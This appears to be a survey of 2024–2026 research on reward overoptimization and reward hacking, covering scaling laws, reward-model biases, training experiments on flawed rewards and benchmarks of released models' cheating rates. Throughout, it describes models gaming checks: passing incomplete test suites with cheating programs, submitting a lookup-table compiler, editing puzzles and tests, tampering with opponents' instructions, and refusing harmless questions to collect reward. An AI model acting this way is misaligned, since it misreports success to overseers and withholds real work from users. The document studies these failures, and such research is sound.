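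Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

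√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain. Each additional unit of useful KL divergence therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

The experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed √(log M) at every proxy size. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but under both formulas the returns from increasing M diminish quickly.

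Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. If α and β stay the same each time, then by the formula of Gao and colleagues, k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward at a given distance d. Each round after the second would therefore add less than the one before. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which retraining slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

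### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although the researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

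In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that larger policies also gain less at larger model sizes. They trained policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, science and programming. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4 percent for the smallest policy to 1.9 percent for the largest. A stronger model has less room to improve, so the smaller gain isn't evidence of more reward hacking.

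Larger policies did more harm in some of Pan and colleagues' simulators but not here, perhaps partly because training starts from a different point. The simulator policies had to discover an exploit from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model can already write long, confident or flattering answers, and training only has to make them more common. Even a small policy can therefore exploit a reward model that overvalues such answers. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger policy is mainly a better model of the human-written answers it learned from before reinforcement learning.

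The basis for comparison also differs, because Gao and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence. At equal numbers of training steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less from its starting point, so a comparison by steps could have made it look safer. Best-of-n sampling hardly tests whether larger policies are better at finding exploits, because the policy never learns from the reward.

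Comparing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters can rule out a large effect of size in this setting, but not a slow trend. If each doubling of the policy moved the peak 5 percent closer in KL divergence, the difference between these two sizes would be about 11 percent, which would be easy to miss. Over a thousandfold increase in size, it would be 40 percent. The comparison also can't reveal a threshold at some larger size. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

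### Both sizes varied together

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and five reward model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion. The policies wrote short stories. Each reward model was a language model that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately ("Answer-Only") or after writing out its reasoning ("Thinking"). A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, supplied the true reward as Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons.

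Larger reward models helped again, even when they were larger than the policy. Each doubling in the size of an Answer-Only reward model was associated with about 136 more Elo points, enough to win 69 percent of comparisons. The pattern was less regular for Thinking reward models. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model led to slightly better stories than the 14-billion-parameter one.

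The effect of policy size depended on the kind of reward model. When a 4-billion-parameter Thinking model supplied the reward, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. In a related comparison, the proxy rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 after its peak, while its true rating fell from 803 to 501. But when an Answer-Only model supplied the reward, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 and earned the highest true rating in the experiment.

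These results are the clearest sign so far that larger policies can overoptimize sooner, but they don't refute Gao and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues did only one training run per combination of sizes. They also measured the peaks in training steps, and a larger policy may change more per step. Even against the Thinking model, the largest policy reached the highest peak before it declined.

The experiment also casts doubt on choosing reward models by their accuracy on a fixed test. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of size. Raychev and colleagues found that Thinking models were more accurate than Answer-Only models at every size but produced worse stories in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of model also differed in their training, so the written reasoning may not be the cause.

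A high true rating also doesn't prove that the writing is good. In one Answer-Only run, 94 percent of the stories from the best-rated stage began with the same line. When another language model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the Answer-Only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### Direct alignment, where one network has both roles

Some methods use human comparisons without training a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The trained model then contains an implicit reward proportional to log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to answer y.

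*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rates also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fit them well. With loose limits on KL divergence, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

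In these experiments, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest showed little or no overoptimization with one of the three methods. Answer length also explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. Because one network serves as both policy and reward model, these experiments can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. The results are consistent with the benefit of a larger reward model outweighing any harm from a larger policy.

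### What reward models overvalue

Reward models overvalue several surface features besides length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models with those of people and found the most disagreement over vague statements and jargon (over 50 percent) and the least over structured formatting (about 15 percent).

A bias can reverse as developers try to correct it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a math problem along with either a short or a long correct one. An older model favored the long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized length and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely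 sure."

Two of the five models allow a fairly clean comparison of size because they share a training procedure and come from the same Qwen3 family. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The 0.6-billion-parameter model favored the user's wrong answer 43 percent of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so 24 percent of the time. Training matters at least as much as size, since two other reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model favored the wrong answer 31 and 58 percent of the time.

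*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 967 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was good and the other had a flaw that a careless judge might miss, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the argument or a deleted caveat. In the legal and policy pairs, which made up just over half the total, the two answers were almost equal in length. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the good answer higher.

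| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

Size alone doesn't prevent these errors. The largest model did worse than one with 3 billion parameters, and the two 8-billion-parameter models were 12 points apart. But the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 did about 10 points better than the smaller InternLM2 model. Size seems to help within a model family, but differences in training between families can outweigh it.

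HARVE repairs a reward model without retraining it. These models calculate the score as a weighted sum of internal features. Liu and colleagues took cases where a model had scored a flawed answer above a good one, found the directions in which the two answers' features differed, and removed those directions from the weights. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the repaired models scored the good answer higher 21 percentage points more often on average. Removing only a general direction for length and polish didn't help on average, so the errors involve more than one surface feature. They did not train a policy against the repaired models, which might have exposed other errors.

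In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model to correct for length bias. They then used the corrected scores to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, with four random seeds per setting. The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers, even with the true rewards known, can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved the problem to another feature. Detecting this requires checking the policy's answers after optimization and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included that evidence.

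## Experiments training language and vision-language models on flawed rewards

Researchers usually discover a learned reward model's flaws only after a policy has exploited them. Several experiments from 2026 instead trained models of different sizes on scoring methods with known weaknesses. Their results conflict. Larger models hacked the reward more in programming tasks and less in a task with images, and size made no difference when a weak grader scored medical answers.

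### Programming tasks

Beigi and colleagues trained language models on programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, which a program could also satisfy in three ways without solving the problem. A complete suite supplied the true reward. All the models had the same training budget, and these were the results at the end:

| Parameters | Hack rate | Probe score |
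|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The probe score measures how well a model understands the gap between the tests and the task, an ability the researchers call PRIME. They show the model a fixed set of cheating programs and ask whether each one solves the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The score is the share of programs for which the model answers all three questions clearly and specifically.

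The hack rates fit a steady rise with model size as well as they fit the "threshold-like" effect that Beigi and colleagues describe. The rate rose by 0.18 per doubling between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (about 2.2 doublings), and by 0.17 in the single doubling from 7 to 14 billion. There could still be a jump between 1.5 and 7 billion, but testing three sizes can't reveal it. The apparent phase transitions in simulators raised a similar problem.

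The comparison may also be between a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, at 7 billion parameters and an instruction-trained model at 14 billion. The probe score of 0.62 at 7 billion equals the score the paper gives elsewhere for the base model, while the instruction-trained version scored 0.74. The figures at 14 billion match those of the main experiment, which used an instruction-trained model. If the two models do differ in this way, part of the difference between their results comes from instruction training. The paper also lists a 32-billion-parameter model but gives no hack rate for it.

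The length of training also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model began to hack regularly only around step 164, and its hack rate rose over the last sixty steps of training. A smaller model that learned the same exploit more slowly would look resistant when training stopped. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when detectable hacking will begin, successfully predicted how the onset shifts with model size, learning rate and the number of answers sampled.

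Khalifa and colleagues also concluded that larger models and models specialized for code are more vulnerable. They trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which a model can edit both the problem and the test. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight learned to hack. One was a 7-billion-parameter code model, but the other was a 3-billion-parameter general model, and the 7-billion-parameter general model from the same family did not hack.

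Some larger models became more vulnerable to reward hacking after they were fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, so 190 of the examples, or about 1.2 percent, were hacks. In the final evaluation of the reinforcement learning that followed, two general models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had hacking rates above 96 percent, while two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters stayed below 20 percent. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly hacked at all.

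This is weak evidence about size, because the training method also changed. Khalifa and colleagues adjusted every parameter of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, for the larger ones. The small models could also learn the hacks. In a later test with only 2,000 examples, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a hack rate of about 80 percent whether 5, 10 or 20 percent of the examples were hacks. The 5 percent set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the 190 the model had seen before, but they made up a larger share of the examples.

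Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hack rate was 41 percent for the 7-billion-parameter code model, 38 percent for the general model of the same size and 17 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. These rates slightly support the claim about code models but don't support the claim about size, since the largest model had the lowest rate.

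### A reversal at 70 billion parameters

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) taught open models to hack by fine-tuning them on examples. They then used consistency training, in which each model answered new prompts and was trained further on its own answers. Some of their methods selected which answers to train on, such as those to which the model assigned the highest probability. Consistency training doesn't optimize a flawed reward, so these experiments test whether a hacking habit persists, not whether a model will discover one.

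For models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, this further training reduced hacking in 58 percent of runs, and the hack rate fell by 9.1 percentage points on average. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced hacking in none of ten runs, and the hack rate rose by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently, so the hacking persists when they are trained to be self-consistent.

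The ten runs used five methods on two versions of one Llama model, with a single random seed. The 70-billion-parameter models also went through their training examples 20 times, compared with three times for the smaller ones in the hacking experiment. Training a model on its own hacks that many times could entrench them whatever the model's size.

The same experiment included models that had learned the shortcut of rating a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance. Further training reduced reliance on this shortcut in nine of ten runs at 70 billion parameters, by 25.5 points on average, but in only 46 percent of runs on smaller models. If size caused these differences, greater model size made a learned shortcut easier to remove but a hacking habit harder.

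### Refusing to answer questions about pictures

Yao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that larger models hack less. They trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL family. Each model received a picture and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The most common hack was to refuse a harmless question. The researchers varied the models, rewards and algorithms but not the size of the pictures, so the results don't show how input dimensionality affects hacking.

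The simplest reward, called outcome-only, checked whether the model had refused but not whether its answer was any good. A second reward also counted words shared with a reference answer, and a third added points for naming things in the picture. The hack rates were:

| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
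| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and picture keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Hacking declined with model size under all three rewards. With the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the decline occurred below 8 billion parameters. The test had 320 questions, so the difference between 19.1 and 18.3 percent is only about three answers. The 2-billion-parameter model was the only one the researchers fine-tuned at reduced numerical precision before reinforcement learning, which may explain part of its high hacking rate.

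Adding the reference answer lowered the hack rate at every size. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model had a lower rate than the 32-billion-parameter model had under the outcome-only reward. Picture keywords raised the rate slightly at every size, probably because a model could earn the points by naming objects without using them in its answer. In a separate task with charts, the researchers had another model judge whether answers were based on the picture, and the hack rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

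The outcome-only reward gives one possible reason why size helped. Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. If a model gives a question a probability p of being risky, refusing is worth

3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5,

and answering is worth the same amount with the opposite sign. Refusing therefore pays whenever p is above one third. In the training data, 36 percent of the questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best by refusing everything. A model that could tell them apart would earn more by answering the harmless ones. Larger models are probably better at this, so for them the highest reward would lie closer to the intended behavior.

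Even so, under the outcome-only reward, 54.9 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs were worse than before reinforcement learning, although only 18.3 percent counted as hacks. Their average quality fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the smallest model. The length adjustment may partly explain this. It subtracted 0.01 points per word, so a helpful 100-word answer earned 0.9 points less than almost any ten-word answer that wasn't a refusal.

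When the reward included the reference answer, average quality rose at every model size. But the share of outputs that got worse did not fall steadily with size. It was 40.0 percent at 2 billion parameters, 35.3 percent at 4 billion, 41.7 percent at 8 billion and 26.4 percent at 32 billion.

### An extreme reward and three algorithms

Yao and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted 1 for most other responses, whatever the question. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using three algorithms that compare each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DAPO modifies GRPO, partly by changing the limits on how far each update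 can move the policy.

The effect of size depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, the hack rate was between 48 and 53 percent at every size, and with RLOO it was 67 or 68 percent. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 percent at 4 billion and 45.5 percent at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues suggest that only the larger models can keep their answers varied under DAPO's limits, but they did not test this separately.

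RLOO's hack rate stayed level as model size increased, but the share of harmless questions on which the model's output got worse rose from 79.5 percent at 2 billion parameters to 86.1 percent at 8 billion. A model that refused every question would still have a hack rate below 100 percent, because correctly refusing a risky question never counts as a hack.

### A grader that gives credit too easily

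Model size made no visible difference in an experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The models answered open-ended medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini, serving as a weak grader, graded each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers checked its decisions against those of three stronger models.

At regular intervals, the researchers measured the weighted share of a policy's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. This share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points during training for all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent for the 7-billion-parameter policy and did not trend upward.

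Most of the false credit came from ordinary leniency by the grader, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A policy of any size can write such answers, so extra capability may offer little advantage in finding the flaw. But the measure is the share of new credits that were false, so a larger policy could collect more or fewer false credits overall without changing it.

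### Knowing how to hack and doing it

One possible reason for the disagreement is that some exploits take more skill than others. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the model began to assess correctness around step 27, to predict what the tests would accept around step 47 and to explain how a cheating program worked around step 103. It began hacking regularly about 60 steps after that. Among training stages with hack rates below 5 percent, those with high probe scores were followed twenty steps later by a hack rate of 37 percent, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores.

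The researchers then suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with this understanding, and the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly lacked the understanding, which is a plausible reason it rarely hacked. A model needs no similar understanding to refuse a question about a picture, or to use the exploit that the 3-billion-parameter model found in Countdown-Code, which was to change the puzzle to fit an answer it could already compute.

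But models that can hack don't always do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from trivial to difficult. Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for them. Varying the settings and giving the models feedback on their first attempts did not change this.

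EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. When not asked, the smaller model, GPT-OSS, still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5 percent.

Model family mattered less in Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, where base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all had hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50. Instruction training had a less predictable effect. The instruction-trained Llama model had the highest probe score of any model, 0.82, but its hack rate, 0.48, was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models.

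A model can also keep the ability to hack after it stops hacking. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the true reward, its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03, but its probe score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed reward, the model returned to regular hacking in 22 steps. A low hack rate in a large model may therefore reflect its latest reward more than its ability to hack.

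### Whether the exploit beats an honest attempt

Training strengthens an exploit only if the exploit scores better than what the model would otherwise do. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Some of the judges accepted certain empty or meaningless answers as correct. The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs, each with one run on hard problems and one on easy problems. In seven pairs the model learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and in none did it do so only on the easy ones.

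They used GRPO with groups of eight answers. If the judge accepts a share q of a group, each accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20 percent of the answers, roughly the rate on the hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64 percent, roughly the rate on the easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group, so it has a much stronger effect on the policy.

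The exploit also has to succeed more often than the policy's usual answers. If the judge accepts the exploit with probability a and the usual answers with probability q, the average effect of using the exploit is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

An exploit that works 60 percent of the time has a value of 1.0 for a small model that succeeds on 20 percent of problems, so training makes the exploit more common. For a large model that succeeds on 80 percent, the same exploit has a value of −0.5, so training makes it rarer. An exploit that always works has values of 2.0 for the small model and 0.5 for the large one, so it becomes more common in both.

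Lyu and colleagues trained policies of only one size, so applying the formula to larger models is an extrapolation, but the formula could explain much of the disagreement. Exploits that defeat a test suite can work almost every time, so even a model that solves half of its problems honestly gains from using them. The 14-billion-parameter model in the programming experiment did stop writing honest solutions that it had been able to write. Under the outcome-only reward for picture questions, by contrast, a model loses points by refusing a question it recognizes as harmless, so greater skill removes the incentive to refuse such questions.

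### How often the exploit appears before training

Lyu and colleagues also tested how much an exploit's starting rate matters. They define an exploit's exposure as the number of times per training step that the starting policy would use it successfully. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 4 percent of them and succeeds against the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 6.1.

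The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 training steps. The exploits that took hold had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before doing so.

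The researchers had to fine-tune the policy on exploits to produce these results, because only 19 of its 174,760 answers had contained one before. Even with a judge that accepted every exploit, the exposure would have been less than 0.03 rewarded exploits per step, so collecting 300 rewards would have taken more than 10,000 steps. This makes it less surprising that 190 hacks among 15,600 examples had such a large effect in Countdown-Code. It may also explain why EleutherAI's models learned so slowly.

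A larger model that starts out using an exploit twice as often should learn it in about half as many steps. But a larger model could equally start with a lower rate, for instance if it solves more problems in the intended way. The models that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned all started reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero. Rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both look like zero on a graph, yet the first would expose a model to the exploit 100 times as often. Such small rates are hard to measure. In follow-up work, EleutherAI tried to estimate them by prompting models with reasoning likely to lead to an exploit, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

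The starting rate doesn't fully determine which exploit a model ends up using. In several runs, the model later switched from its first exploit to one that the judge accepted more often. A short training run may therefore mostly show which exploits a model already tends to use, while a longer run gives more reliable exploits time to replace them.

### What each experiment counts as a hack

The experiments also differ in how they treat ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it does well on the proxy tests, so a weak model that fails both sets of tests has a low hack rate. Yao and colleagues' judge could count any generic or irrelevant answer as a hack, and weak models may give such answers whatever the reward.

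The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, which covers only answers whose reward rose during training, partly addresses this. It was higher than the ordinary hack rate for both the smallest model and the 32-billion-parameter model, under both the outcome-only reward and the reward with a reference answer. This suggests that the largest model was still learning some hacks from the reward, even though it had the lowest hack rates. EleutherAI had a similar problem with its programming tests, where many apparent hacks were programs with unintentional bugs that the tests had missed.

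Suppose a small model solves 10 of 100 problems, cheats successfully on 10 and gives useless answers to the other 80. A large model solves 40, cheats successfully on 30 and gives useless answers to 30. The hack rate rises with size from 10 to 30 percent if only successful cheating counts, but falls from 90 to 60 percent if useless answers count too.

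## Comparisons of released AI models

Most of the training experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Tests of released models cover far more capable systems, but developers seldom publish these models' sizes or training methods. Stronger models do better in some of these tests and worse in others, and the largest differences usually have an explanation other than size.

### Stronger coding agents and smaller gaps

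In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their pass rates on visible and held-out tests, but the gap never reached zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for searching through candidate programs.

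The strength of this trend is hard to judge because the researchers plot it without giving a correlation. With eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level. For program length, they do report that each tenfold increase in lines of code added about 27 points to the 90th-percentile gap, with an R² of 0.21, so length explains about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

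Deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models more often wrote features that failed when combined. A gap between visible and held-out test scores can also come from a requirement that nobody tested. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside the benchmark, passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the test suite its developers had used contained only valid programs.

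The most blatant exploit, the compiler made of memorized outputs, resulted partly from the search strategy. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program chose the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests. Either a more honest model or a different rule for choosing among its programs would have helped.

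An earlier version of the study compared three models on two other benchmarks and counted a hack whenever an agent improved a public score without improving a private one. On GPU programs, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hack rate (84.0 percent) and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest (70.5 percent). The order reversed on algorithm problems, where GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest rate (55.7 percent) and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest (33.3 percent). These results suggest that a ranking of models on one benchmark is a poor guide to their ranking on another, although the reversal may be partly chance because the algorithm figures come from only ten problems and vary a lot between runs.

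### Two DeepSeek models of the same size

The best evidence that something other than size affects reward hacking comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which both have 671 billion parameters. The two models share the same initial training, after which DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6 percent for V3 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points.

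Across the 13 models in the benchmark, exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Two models of the same size but with different later training span almost that whole range. But this is only one pair, and reinforcement learning was not the only difference in their later training.

Other companies' models show the same pattern less clearly. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9 percent, while its four reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, had rates of 6.8 to 11.8 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 0.8 and 4.6 percent, but these two models probably differ in size as well.

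Capability explains little of the variation in exploit rates between models. The correlation between success rate and exploit rate, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both completed about 88 percent of the tasks, but their exploit rates were 0 and 11.8 percent, respectively.

### Harder tasks

All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman added data and decoys and tightened time limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. A typical solution without exploits took 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had used no exploits on the standard versions, and their rates rose to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Increases that small could be due to chance for either model alone, but the rate rose for every model tested.

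Roth and colleagues similarly found that hack rates rose with difficulty in their games with planted exploits, for most of the five models and most of the games. They created five levels of difficulty for each game by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Each model played only ten times per level, so the individual rates are rough.

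Both results support the earlier warning from Gabor and colleagues about fixed benchmarks. A stronger model may hack less on these benchmarks only because the tasks have become easy for it, but people tend to give stronger models harder work.

Roth and colleagues also compared 12 models across 21 games. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between hack rate and the share of games won without hacking was about 0.33, but only 0.08 without Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model that won least often and rarely hacked. Hack rates varied greatly with the kind of exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro used planted bugs less often than any other model (8 percent) but tampered with its opponent's instructions most often (31.4 percent).

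### Gridworlds for language models

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. In some of them, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal or the rules.

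In one puzzle, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can exploit its observations instead. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. In another puzzle, a shortcut crosses a forbidden area, and a supervisor is present only some of the time. All four models failed by taking the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so the result isn't evidence that they behave worse when unsupervised.

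The boat race is the study's most striking case, though a doubtful example of reward hacking. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
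| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told the goal | 6.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-5-mini earned less than half as much observed reward by going back and forth as it would have by doing laps, so the strategy was poor even by the proxy. The two Qwen models are also the same size, at 235 billion parameters, but their hidden scores differ by more than 57 points. The one trained to reason at length came closer to the designers' intent, whereas R1-Zero moved further from it, so training can evidently push a model in either direction.

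A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and moved directly onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on four of the puzzles. Across sizes, training raised the observed reward but not the hidden score. They suggest that the models are competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and so stop exploring before they find the safe one. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because cost limited its runs on the only two puzzles in which the observed reward and the hidden score differ.

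### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

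The figures below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker itself, and the rest come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
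| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
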